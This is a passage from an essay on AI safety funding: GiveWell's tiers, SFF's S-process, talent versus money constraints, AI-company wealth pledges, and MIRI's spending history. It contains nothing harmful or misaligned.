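Open Philanthropy was more doubtful about what additional staff would achieve. Much of FHI's most important work came from Nick Bostrom, who already had funding for his own research and gave junior researchers relatively little guidance. Open Philanthropy therefore warned that the impact of more money might "scale strongly sublinearly", meaning that returns might diminish quickly. A reserve partly avoids this problem, since it helps an institute keep people it has already chosen and trained. That may explain why Open Philanthropy still gave FHI more than a year's spending in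 a single grant, although it didn't make this argument itself.

Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had worked at FHI three years earlier. He knew the institute far better than most funders could, but may still have been too lenient towards it. Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whom FHI had hired, what they had produced, and whether the reserves had been useful. Those answers would be better evidence than the grant itself.

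### GiveWell's tiers

A single figure for room for more funding doesn't show whether the first dollar would be more useful than the last. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) divided each charity's funding gap into parts.

- *Capacity-relevant funding* is especially important to a charity's development. It might pay for fundraising staff, let the charity learn to work in a new country, or prevent cuts that would damage its long-term growth.
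- *Execution Level 1* is the amount a charity will probably need for its main programme in the coming year. With less, it is more likely than not that a lack of money will hold the programme back.
- *Execution Level 2* is the amount that gives the charity about an 80 per cent chance of not being short of money.
- *Execution Level 3* raises that chance to about 95 per cent.

GiveWell also wanted its recommendation to bring each top charity at least $1 million, so that other charities would have a reason to try to meet its standards.

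The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) was negotiating $70.4 million of net distributions, and could continue only if it had the money. It held $18.5 million and would probably receive another $1.6 million from donors whom GiveWell had not influenced, so GiveWell calculated a funding gap of $50.3 million. GiveWell counted the first $6.5 million as capacity-relevant, because it would pay for AMF to work in a fifth country with a fifth partner, and put the other $43.8 million in Execution Level 1. Reaching Level 2 would take a further $24 million, and reaching Level 3 another $24 million.

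GiveWell then ranked every part of every charity's gap, taking into account the quality of the programme and how likely the charity was to need the money. It had already decided to recommend that Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, grant these charities about $44.4 million, so it worked down the list until that amount ran out. Where several parts tied, it allocated equal amounts to each until it had filled one, then continued with the others. AMF received the largest recommendation, $22.8 million.

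This method can rank a weaker programme equal to a stronger one. GiveWell estimated that AMF's nets were about ten times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers. But it ranked $8.8 million to develop GiveDirectly as an organisation equal to AMF's Level 1 gap, because it placed such a high value on growth in a charity's capacity. GiveWell also rated Deworm the World's programme as highly as AMF's, but ranked the charity third for individual donors because Good Ventures would already have filled its most important needs.

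GiveWell knew that its estimate for AMF could be badly wrong. It had stopped recommending AMF at the end of 2013 because the charity was struggling to reach agreements for large distributions, and AMF reached no new agreements in 2015. GiveWell called giving AMF more money a good but risky bet, and thought it might recommend much less the following year.

An institute could use the same tiers for hiring. Suppose each researcher costs $250,000 a year, and the director thinks she has a 50 per cent chance of finding no more than two good candidates, an 80 per cent chance of finding no more than three, and a 95 per cent chance of finding no more than four. Level 1 is then $500,000, Level 2 is $750,000 and Level 3 is $1 million. The money for a third researcher has a 50 per cent chance of being useful that year, and the money for a fourth 20 per cent. If a researcher does 2.5 times as much good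 per dollar as the bar, the third $250,000 is worth 1.25 times the bar on average and the fourth half the bar, ignoring any value unspent money has as a reserve. A funder should therefore stop at Level 2. It might first pay for an operations manager, since that post is capacity-relevant and would give the director more time to train newcomers.

Ranking funding gaps doesn't tell a funder how much to spend in total. Good Ventures' *Giving Now vs. Later* describes this difficulty for a young foundation, which has to decide whether to make a grant or save the money for opportunities it hasn't found yet. Good Ventures' grants would leave $27.5 million of AMF's Level 1 gap unfilled, even though GiveWell ranked that gap above all the others that remained. A donor who assumed AMF could use no more than Good Ventures gave would have missed what GiveWell considered the best opportunity for other donors.

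### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its assessors to draw marginal value curves and uses a program to turn them into grants. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, which is called the S-process because it relies on a simulation, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. It has five main steps:

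1. Each assessor estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do, and how much the applicant could receive before another dollar did no good at all. These two figures give a line, which the assessor can also bend into a curve.
2. The assessors discuss the applications and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the assessors, according to how much he values letting each of them direct more of his money.
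4. The program hands out the money in small steps. The funder's curves determine which assessor directs the next step, and that assessor's curves determine which applicant gets it. The program then lowers the marginal values to take account of the money already given.
5. The funder makes any final changes and decides whether to follow the recommendations.

Suppose one assessor has $1 million to divide between institutes A and B. The first dollar to A does 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1 million. The first dollar to B does 6 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $1.5 million. If A receives $*a* million and B receives $*b* million, the marginal value of a dollar is 10 − 10*a* at A and 6 − 4*b* at B.

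A gets the first $400,000, after which its next dollar would do 6 units of good, the same as B's first. From then on, A's marginal value falls 2.5 times as fast per dollar as B's, so B gets $5 for every $2 that goes to A. Of the remaining $600,000, B gets about $429,000 and A gets about $171,000, which brings A's total to about $571,000. Another dollar would then do about 4.3 units of good at either.

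The assessor estimated that B could have used $1.5 million before further money became worthless. B received less than a third of that because the assessor had only $1 million and A was a better use for much of it. With a second million, the assessor would give B about $714,000. The curves would be much more useful to other donors than the grants, because donors could use them to work out each institute's room for more funding at any bar. Assessors are free to publish their own inputs if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues.

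The S-process also favours applicants that at least one assessor is excited about. Suppose three assessors think the first dollar to an institute would do 12, 0 and 0 units of good, and each could do 5 units with that dollar elsewhere. The average is 4, so a committee that averaged its members' opinions would give the institute nothing, but under the S-process the first assessor can fund it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how much this can matter. Twelve assessors worked in three groups, with six people in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The program also simulated a thirteenth assessor by averaging everyone's curves. MIRI's recommended total was $1.607 million, of which $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track, $46,000 from the Main Track, and nothing from the Fairness Track or the simulated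 assessor. FAR AI, another AI safety research organisation, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the simulated assessor, which suggests broad but milder support.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted 89 organisations in that round, about two-thirds of which received nothing from the simulated assessor. Many organisations therefore depended on the support of a few assessors, who might not return for the next round. The other assessors did not necessarily think little of these organisations, because money from an enthusiastic assessor reduces the value of giving an organisation more.

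The amounts differ a lot from the previous year's, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

| Organisation | Recommended in 2024 | Recommended in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project | $505,000 | $2,035,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
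| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $1,083,000 | $565,000 |
| MATS Research | $639,000 | $289,000 |
| MIRI | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Palisade Research | $586,000 | $1,133,000 |

Some of these changes probably reflect real changes in need. MIRI was not running a fundraiser in 2024 but wanted $6 million in 2025, and the AI Policy Institute planned to more than triple its spending. The fund also had more to give, and its total recommendations rose from $19.0 million to $34.3 million. Even so, the amounts for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and MATS Research each fell by about half or more.

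The assessors had changed too. None of those publicly named for the Main Track in 2024, who included the blogger Scott Alexander and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, were among those named for 2025. The program also gave better evaluations to applicants who agreed to take some of their money as a matching grant, because it counted the outside donations they would have to raise. An institute could therefore receive a larger recommendation than a rival with the same plans.

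### Interpreting a refusal

A funder may refuse an application without fully evaluating it. To be guaranteed consideration in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, an applicant first had to win an early grant from a "Speculator", someone whom Tallinn or the fund's advisers trust to approve such grants. Over 95 per cent of the applications that assessors evaluated in past rounds had passed this stage. Because assessors had limited time, the fund required them to skim every application that passed, but not to evaluate each one fully. An assessor with 100 hours for 150 applications, for example, would have an average of 40 minutes for each.

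Refusals from several funders are also less independent than they look. The assessors in an S-process round discuss applications before they finish their curves, and many people in AI safety have worked together. The assessors for the 2025 Main Track included Nate Soares, a former executive director of MIRI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once helped to manage FHI. The S-process has rules to stop assessors from funding organisations where they have a conflict of interest, but these can't make their opinions independent.

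Suppose half of the institutes that ask for money have a good use for it. A selective funder refuses 50 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the others. After one refusal, the chance that an institute has a good use for the money falls from 50 to 36 per cent. Three independent refusals would reduce it to 15 per cent, but if the second and third funders copy the first funder's decision, it stays at 36 per cent. A grant from the first funder would have raised it to 83 per cent.

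In this example, a grant is much stronger evidence than a refusal because the funder turns down most applicants, including half of the good ones. If Mowshowitz is right that the fund can no longer support every good applicant, some of those it refused had room for more funding. A refusal from Coefficient Giving is less likely to be due to a lack of money, although its staff's time is still limited.

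A donor should try to find out why a funder turned down an institute or gave it less than it asked for. If the funder doubted that the director could manage more people, other donors have reason to worry too. If the funder liked the plan but had already paid for half the budget, the institute may be an unusually good opportunity for another donor. The director may not know the real reason, or may prefer a flattering one, so it is better to ask the funder directly. The donor can also ask whether the funder would object to someone else paying for the rest of the plan, or would rather see that money go to a different institute.

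## Whether people or money is the limit

A funder can pay for another researcher only if a suitable person wants the job and somebody has time to supervise them. An institute's room for more funding therefore depends partly on how many good people are looking for work and what richer institutes can offer them. People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, have argued for about a decade over whether people or money is the limit. Until around 2022, grantmakers mostly thought that AI safety had more money than good projects to spend it on. In 2023 some of them thought the opposite, and by 2026 the prospect of very large gifts from the founders and staff of AI companies had changed the argument again.

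### How much a recent hire was worth

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of effective altruist organisations. The 2018 survey asked how much money they would need to receive that day to make up for a typical recent recruit being unable to work for anyone for the next three years. In both years the median answer was several hundred thousand dollars for a junior employee and millions for a senior one (80,000 Hours, 2018, *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*).

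Taken literally, these answers suggest that a good applicant could do far more for such an organisation by joining it than by taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating $50,000 a year. Readers pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with how the organisations hired. Together they had hired only about 30 to 50 people over the past year, and they sometimes rejected candidates who seemed well qualified.

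80,000 Hours returned to the puzzle in May 2019. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* offers four explanations:

- The leaders may simply have been wrong. Most seem to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought, and it is easier to picture losing a colleague than to think of everything a large sum could pay for.
- The people they hired may have been much better than the next candidates. If each new employee takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time, someone who produces $150,000 of value a year adds $50,000, while someone who produces $110,000 adds only $10,000. The first produces 36 per cent more but is worth five times as much.
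- The organisations may have found it so easy to raise money that they placed little value on more of it.
- A recent hire has already got through the selection process. If finding a replacement takes a month of senior staff time worth $100,000, anyone already in the job is worth $100,000 more than an equally good stranger.

A funder should worry most about the third explanation. Suppose losing a certain researcher for three years would do as much harm as taking $300,000 from a charity that badly needs it. A director whose institute needs money just as badly will answer $300,000. If an institute already has nearly everything it can use, so that its next dollar does only a tenth as much good, its director will answer $3 million for an equally good researcher. A very high answer may therefore mean that an institute has little room for more funding. Leaders could have allowed for this by imagining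 giving the spare money to someone else, but 80,000 Hours expected that many had not.

80,000 Hours did not know how much each explanation contributed, and advised job seekers and funders not to rely on the figures. The staff member who wrote the question said that framing it around past hires was probably a mistake. In a draft replacement, still untested, a genie offers the leader a choice. It will either create an applicant as far ahead of the next best candidate as the last hire seemed to be, or give a sum of money to whichever organisations the leader names.

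This works better because the money can go wherever it would do the most good. A funder could similarly ask a single director whether she would prefer one more researcher as good as her last hire or $500,000 for any institute she likes. If she chooses the money for her own institute, it is probably short of funds. If she chooses it for another institute, she probably thinks that one can use the money better.

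### Why organisations did not hire faster

The organisations in the survey all had fewer than 30 staff, and most followed the usual advice that new projects should hire slowly. In 2018, 80,000 Hours suggested thinking of such an organisation as having a limited number of hiring slots each year. An institute with two slots gains a great deal if better people fill them, but gains nothing from ten more applicants who are merely good enough. One bad hire can also temporarily undo the work of several good ones. Penrose's limit on growth applies here too, because managers may not trust newcomers with important work until they have supervised them for a long time.

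Several commenters on the post thought "talent-constrained" was a misleading label. An organisation short of money can use more money, but these organisations could not use many of the talented people who applied. One commenter said, more accurately, that they lacked the capacity to put more talent to work.

Another commenter thought talent was scarce only for senior jobs. Organisations would hire almost anyone who could lead a research group or run operations, because such people need little supervision and can supervise others, but few people could do those jobs. For junior jobs, there were many more good candidates than places, and even a manager who did nothing but train juniors could not look after dozens at once.

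The two shortages are connected, since each additional research leader makes room for several juniors. Suppose an institute has ten good junior applicants, but its two leaders already supervise five people each and can't take on more. It has no use for money to hire juniors. If it finds a third leader, it can hire that leader and five juniors, and at $250,000 each it can use another $1.5 million a year.

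The burden of taking on new staff also affects whether to work for an organisation or donate to it. One commenter argued that every hidden burden of a new employee is another reason to donate instead, since a donation needs no training or supervision. The question's writer replied that a donation brings the same burdens if the organisation spends it on new staff. Each is right in some cases, depending on how the money is spent. Money for higher salaries, computing, or avoiding layoffs of trained staff takes up much less of managers' time than money for new posts.

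All this makes it hard to say what a shortage of money or people in a whole field would mean. Suppose one institute has $3 million it can't spend because it needs a rare kind of mathematician, while another has two good engineers waiting and lacks the $500,000 to pay them. Together they have a surplus of $2.5 million, but a donor could still do a lot of good by giving the second institute $500,000, because institutes rarely pass their spare money on to others.

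### The reversal in 2023

In July 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*. For several years, grantmakers had told him they had more than enough money for every project they found promising. In the month or two before he wrote it, he had begun to hear the opposite. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round that year, had received far more applications that met a basic standard than it could pay for, and the Long-Term Future Fund could not fund everything it wanted to.

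Wentworth was not a grantmaker and was passing on casual conversations, but people with more direct knowledge of funding broadly agreed. A member of the Long-Term Future Fund confirmed that the fund could use more money, and a commenter from FAR AI said that FAR definitely could too. FAR would still rather hire someone good than receive that person's donations, but by a much smaller margin than before. One commenter blamed the shortage on the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had encouraged many new projects with money that then disappeared.

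It was less clear whether people or money limited Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). One commenter had heard from its staff that they had too few qualified grantmakers to give out money quickly. Another replied that after FTX failed, Open Philanthropy had publicly raised its funding bar because less money was available overall, as a funder does when money is the limit.

A third commenter compared the two funders' AI safety grants in 2022:

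| | Open Philanthropy | Long-Term Future Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | over $70 million | about $5 million |
| Number of grants | 53 | 135 |
| Average grant | about $1.3 million | $38,000 |
| Median grant | $239,000 | $19,000 |

The smaller fund made more than twice as many decisions with about a fourteenth of the money. If a grantmaker needs roughly as much time to assess a $20,000 application as a $1 million one, a short-staffed funder will prefer the large grant. The commenter concluded that money was scarcer for individuals and small projects than for established organisations, and thought it might even be easier for a well-known organisation to get $1 million than for a stranger to get $10,000. Someone else suggested that the real dividing line was whether grantmakers knew the applicant.

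Wentworth also noted that which gifts are useful depends on whether people or money is the limit. Paying for training and recruitment makes sense while money is plentiful and good researchers are scarce, but training more researchers is much less useful when good ones are already going unfunded.

In September 2023, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models might deceive their users, was hiring. One of its founders estimated that many more applicants met a reasonable standard than it could take. He guessed that the field had about twice as many people who could contribute within a month as it had places for them, and perhaps twenty times as many who could contribute within six months if they had a decent mentor. He expected existing organisations to grow too slowly to employ them, so he wanted funders to pay for new ones. For example, a funder might give up to five people between $100,000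 and $300,000 each to work together for a year.

He had just started an organisation and admitted that this made him biased. His estimate of two to twenty was an intuition that he hoped someone would check. Almost all the difference between two and twenty comes from people who need a mentor first, which suggests that mentors were much scarcer than applicants. He argued that mentors have to start somewhere, and that many fairly junior researchers would supervise others well if given the chance. He also thought that little would be lost if half the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would not otherwise have worked on AI safety.

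That last point holds for people who could not find another job in the field. It is weaker for founders, because existing institutes would often have hired them as research leaders. If a new institute takes a leader who could have supervised five people elsewhere, the field gains jobs only if the new institute eventually employs more than five people.

These reports can all be true. There were many applicants, small projects were short of money, and the largest funder had too few people to assess them. The number of people who could lead a team or assess a grant had not kept up with the money or the number of applicants.

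### Managers, grantmakers and vacancies in 2025 and 2026

The best evidence that grantmakers' time was limiting spending comes from Coefficient Giving. Its technical AI safety team roughly tripled in size in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. A member of the team said the grants' value per dollar had stayed about the same. If the team had already been funding nearly every good project in 2024, the next $100 million should have done noticeably less good.

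This is far from proof, because the grantmakers were judging the value of their own grants before most of the results were known. But it suggests that there were good proposals no one had yet read. In November 2025, the team still had only three people who investigated grants, or about $47 million of grants each. One Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed that 30 to 60 people in the world were seriously assessing AI safety grants.

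An institute can look short of money only because no funder has had time to read its application. A small donor who already knows the institute well can then be unusually useful, because the donor can decide in a week on a grant that might wait months at a large funder. However, the donor may only be paying for something the large funder would have covered later.

For job seekers, the complaint of 2018 had returned by February 2026, when EA Forum users debated *80,000 Hours says we need more people*. Nick Laing questioned whether it made sense to urge more people into AI work if organisations could not manage those who already wanted to join. He wondered whether the field first needed more jobs, or more junior posts in which people could learn. A common answer is that many applicants with excellent credentials lack the specific skills and field knowledge a post requires. If so, a field that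 can train people should be able to fix this within a few years.

Counting applications isn't enough to tell whether people or money is the limit, because the same people apply to many places. Suppose the same 100 people apply for one job at each of ten institutes. Each institute can report that it accepts 1 per cent of applicants, although there are only ten people for each job. If 90 of the 100 are clearly unsuitable, there is only one suitable person for each job, and the last institute to choose must take whoever is left. In 2019, 80,000 Hours estimated that an application to an effective altruist organisation had a less than 10 per cent chance of success, with 20 to 40 posts opening a year. That shows the jobs were hard to get, but it is weak evidence of how many good people went without one.

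Forethought, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Palisade Research planned to hire roughly 10 to 15 people between them, while Jacob Tsimerman's new institute may take on up to 100 mathematicians by September 2027. If it succeeds, it will recruit mostly from university mathematics departments, so it may not take many candidates from the other institutes. A new institute that wanted as many experienced AI safety researchers would have to hire many of them from existing institutes.

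Organisations competing for the same people can also use up funding by raising pay, which Coefficient Giving has encouraged some grantees to do. Suppose a field spends $300 million a year on 1,000 people, at $300,000 each. If its funding rises by 50% to $450 million, but the cost per person rises by 20% to $360,000, it can employ 1,250 people, only 25% more than before. But much of the argument for higher pay is that it may attract people from AI companies who would not have come for less.

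A funder can learn more about a single institute from its last hiring round than from any of these figures. The director could list the final ten candidates she turned down and give the main reason for each. If she would have hired four of them with more money, the institute is short of money. If she had nobody to supervise them, a grant for another research leader might help. If none was good enough, a larger grant will probably go unspent.

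### Money from Anthropic and OpenAI

The money that might reach AI safety has grown substantially on paper. The Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their wealth was worth $37.8 billion in March 2026. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put its value at nearly $80 billion by October, based on the latest private share price. Anthropic began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and the pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much, or to whom.

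Anthropic has two other channels for giving:

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 5 per cent of the company's shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- About half the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion, at $95 a share.

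Very little of this money can move yet. Staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), but many cannot sell or give away most of the rest until spring 2027. The founders may have to wait up to a year from the listing, though they can release some shares after about six months. Many gifts will go first into donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing money on. The Public Benefit Fund has no deadline either. *From Carnegie to Claude*, in The New Indian Express, reports that the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and so, unlike a private foundation, does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

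The OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, owned 26 per cent of the company when it restructured in 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. One of the foundation's three initial programmes, AI Resilience, pays for technical ways to reduce the risks of AI, and some AI safety institutes could presumably apply to it.

Most of the gifts announced by late November have gone elsewhere, and none of the following is a grant to an AI safety research institute. Anthropic has promised $200 million to study and respond to AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at non-profits, and $50 million for non-profits around San Francisco. It also gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, which Canelakes counts as policy spending rather than charity. The OpenAI Foundation is giving more than $125 million for health data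 (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

That is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff will do, since most of them have not yet been able to give. If 5% of the staff's pledged shares and Anthropic's matching shares went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $380 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. But if most staff prefer global health or animal welfare, or leave the money in donor-advised funds, a small institute's funding may hardly change. A director who hires now, relying on these pledges, is taking a large risk.

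### A scenario for the next decade

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much of this money could reach AI safety and how much the field could use. He calls the estimate a scenario, not a forecast. The model starts with the value of donors' shares, then allows for when they can sell, how much they pay out each year, and what part of that goes to AI safety, strictly defined. It then compares the result with what the field could spend responsibly.

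In the central case, funding rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027, jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, and stays near that level until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028. The amount it can use well catches up with funding in 2033 and reaches $14.86 billion in 2035, more than twice what donors offer. Between 2028 and 2032, donors have to save about $20 billion for later, spend it elsewhere, or use it to build the field's capacity.

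The jump comes from two sources, the Anthropic founders and the OpenAI Foundation, under the model's assumption that both can start selling their shares in 2028. The founders have the smaller pool, $78.3 billion against the foundation's $221.5 billion, but they provide more each year, about $3.68 billion against $3.17 billion. These amounts imply that the founders give 4.7 per cent of their pool to AI safety each year and the foundation gives 1.4 per cent, though neither has announced such a figure.

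Some of the inputs are already out of date. If the model's founder pool is the same as the founders' pledge, the listing has raised it from $78.3 billion to $112 billion. With everything else unchanged, the money on offer in 2028 would rise by nearly $1.6 billion, but the amount the field could use that year would stay the same. The founders can also begin selling shares in 2027, so some of their money could arrive sooner than the model assumes.

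The prediction that there will be too much money in 2028 depends much less on these figures than on the estimate of $0.92 billion and how fast it grows. Donors could give 87 per cent less than in the central case and still offer as much as the field can use, according to the model.

The published totals imply that the amount the field can use well grows by about 60 per cent a year from 2025 until 2032, and more slowly afterwards. The next table shows the effect of other growth rates after 2028, assuming that the field can use $0.92 billion well in 2028 and that $6.84 billion is on offer every year.

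| Yearly growth in usable money | Capacity catches up in | Total left over before then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 2037 | $38 billion |
| 40% | 2034 | $26 billion |
| 60% | 2033 | $20 billion |
| 100% | 2031 | $14 billion |

Growth of 60 per cent a year is fast for a research field. At Forethought's cost of $325,000 a person, $0.92 billion pays for about 2,800 people and $6.84 billion for about 21,000. If existing institutes grew by 30 per cent a year and new ones supplied the rest, the field would need about 55 new institutes in 2029 and about 225 more in 2032 alone, each spending $5 million a year. Each would need someone capable of running it. The Apollo founder thought a handful of existing organisations could make the field ten times larger in about four years, which is growth of 78 per cent a year. If he was right, the field would need far fewer new institutes.

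However, the model's starting point looks too low. Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025, more than the model's total for all donors, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Part of the gap is because Coefficient Giving's figure includes security and field-building, and many of its grants cover two or three years of spending. But if the field could use twice as much in 2028 as Chuzeville assumes, growth of 60 per cent a year would let it catch up in 2031.

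Money for computing could also raise the field's capacity without adding many people. A team of ten that spends $2.5 million on salaries might usefully spend another $5 million on experiments with large models. An institute that mainly writes policy papers or proves theorems couldn't do that, so it would have much less room for more funding.

Chuzeville's model treats the limit on good spending as a ceiling, but donors can go above it by accepting worse work. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one commenter feared that if a government spent $100 billion on alignment, projects with little connection to the problem might soon make up more than 90 per cent of the field. The people running them would then decide what counted as success and who got the next grants. Another commenter replied that cancer research is wasteful too, yet achieves far more than a few hundred perfectly coordinated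 people could. The first answered that clinical trials eventually show which cancer treatments work, while alignment research has no such test. This objection is strong against spending $100 billion a year, but the other commenter pointed out that alignment then had fewer researchers than linguistics.

Some of the leftover money could pay for what the field needs in order to grow. The Associated Press reported that GiveDirectly found a shortage of mobile phones would slow the growth of its cash transfers, so it raised money to build a phone supply chain before any windfall arrived. An AI safety institute could likewise have two promising researchers start leading their first small teams a year before it expects to expand. This training would cost little if the new money never comes, and would let the institute hire ten people instead of two if it does.

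A large influx of money into AI safety would increase a small institute's room for more funding in one way and reduce it in another. Funders would lower their bar, so a candidate who was not quite worth hiring in 2026 might be worth hiring in 2028. But richer institutes would want the same candidate, and might also hire away the research leader who would have supervised them.

### Work that remains short of money

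Some kinds of work could remain short of money even if the field as a whole had a surplus. Political advocacy is the clearest example. American private foundations such as Good Ventures cannot fund election campaigns and can support lobbying only within narrow limits, and Anthropic has said that its Public Benefit Fund will pay for neither, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Individual donors can give their own money to such work. Some advocacy groups can still raise large sums, as Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action shows.

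Projects that the main funder dislikes are also at risk of going unfunded. In early 2025, Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, some groups outside America, and research on whether AI systems might have minds that matter morally. Coefficient Giving has said that the AI safety projects it recommends to other donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal projects it funds with Good Ventures' money, because they include projects that Good Ventures is badly placed to support. Coefficient Giving has an interest in persuading other donors to give, but it also knows better than anyone which projects it has turned down.

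Such gaps can close suddenly. MIRI was among the groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding, but in early 2026 Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million. A small donor who chose MIRI in 2025 because large funders avoided it would have had to reconsider a few months later.

Individuals and very small groups have a more lasting problem, because even a small grant takes time to assess. If a funder has $500 million and five grantmakers, each grantmaker has to give away an average of $100 million. That takes 20 grants of $5 million, or 2,000 grants of $50,000. Giving the same few grantmakers more money could therefore make it harder for an unknown researcher to get $50,000, even while established institutes receive more than they can use. The extra money helps that researcher only if some of it goes through smaller funds or donors willing to read the application themselves.

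## What happened when organisations gained or lost money

One cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI $1.01 million in 2017 and another $15.6 million in 2021. Cryptocurrency prices were high in both years, for reasons unrelated to MIRI's research. An outside change in income like this is a rough natural experiment, because what the institute does next is more likely to be an effect of the money than its cause. Few funding changes are this accidental. For example, Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI more in 2017, but after a favourable review of MIRI's work.

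### MIRI's growth after 2017

The figures below come from MIRI's tax returns, which the news organisation ProPublica collects in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | $2.4M | $1.8M | $3.1M |
| 2017 | $5.9M | $2.1M | $7.6M |
| 2018 | $5.7M | $3.7M | $8.9M |
| 2019 | $4.8M | $6.1M | $8.6M |
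| 2020 | $7.8M | $7.7M | $9.6M |
| 2021 | $25.6M | $6.8M | $29.6M |
| 2022 | $1.9M | $5.3M | $23.8M |
| 2023 | $1.9M | $6.9M | $19.7M |
| 2024 | $1.5M | $6.5M | $15.2M |

MIRI had about 11 research staff at the end of 2017 and wanted ten more within two years. It hired eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020 (MIRI, 2019). The research staff grew by about 30 per cent a year, while spending rose by 72 per cent in 2018 and 65 per cent in 2019. Total spending per research staff member rose from about $190,000 in 2017 to about $320,000 in 2019.

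MIRI spent part of the increase on recruitment, running eight workshops in 2019 and planning ten for 2020. It had also begun to hire software engineers, who can earn high salaries elsewhere. It paid one programmer $428,513 in 2019, more than three times the executive director's pay.

MIRI hired most of the new staff for research it had started in 2017. Today's AI systems learn by gradient descent, a process that adjusts millions of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well, and nobody fully understands the result. MIRI wanted to find a different way to build AI that people could understand well enough to make safe. It kept most of this work secret in case the findings helped others build dangerous systems.

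In December 2019, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that progress on the project had been slower than expected but steady, and that he expected exciting results reasonably soon. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

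MIRI spent $17.4 million from 2018 to 2020, more than twice the $8.0 million it had spent in the seven years from 2010 to 2016. Some of that paid for research outside its main project, including what MIRI considered its most interesting public work of 2020: Cartesian frames, a new way to describe an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when none of one's hypotheses may be true. A donor who judged MIRI by its publications would therefore have learned very little about the main project, where most of the effort was going.

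### Whether MIRI had too much money

If money contributed to the failure, it was the money that paid for MIRI's growth in 2018 and 2019. The large gifts of 2021 can't explain the failure, because they came after MIRI had announced its change of course in December 2020. The $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy isn't a good explanation either, because it arrived in 2020, when the team had already grown to about 20. MIRI expected that grant and the remainder of an earlier one to cover roughly 60 per cent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021.

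MIRI's later hires may have added less than it had hoped. In 2017, it said that each good hire would add about as much as the one before, and in 2019 it still thought that more researchers and engineers would speed up the work. But it gave up on the project in 2020, when its team was at its largest, partly because progress was too slow. The decision also seems to have depended heavily on whether Soares and Yudkowsky still believed in the idea. If the project was short of good ideas, and those came from a few people, extra engineers could test the ideas sooner but probably couldn't supply better ones.

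Testing ideas sooner still has value. A team half the size might have taken until 2022 or 2023 to reach the same conclusion, and MIRI believed it was working to a deadline. The value of the extra staff therefore depends partly on how MIRI used the time it saved.

In the comments on the fundraising appeal in MIRI (2025), an employee called MIRI's failed research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but seems to have meant the same project or its last stage. A critic asked how MIRI had divided its budget between projects and which failures it still considered justified. The employee replied that MIRI doesn't usually have a fixed sum to divide, but decides whether something is worth doing and then looks for the money. He was giving his own view, but if he is right, MIRI's managers seldom have to reject one good project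 to pay for a better one, which makes it hard for anyone, including them, to tell which projects aren't worth funding.

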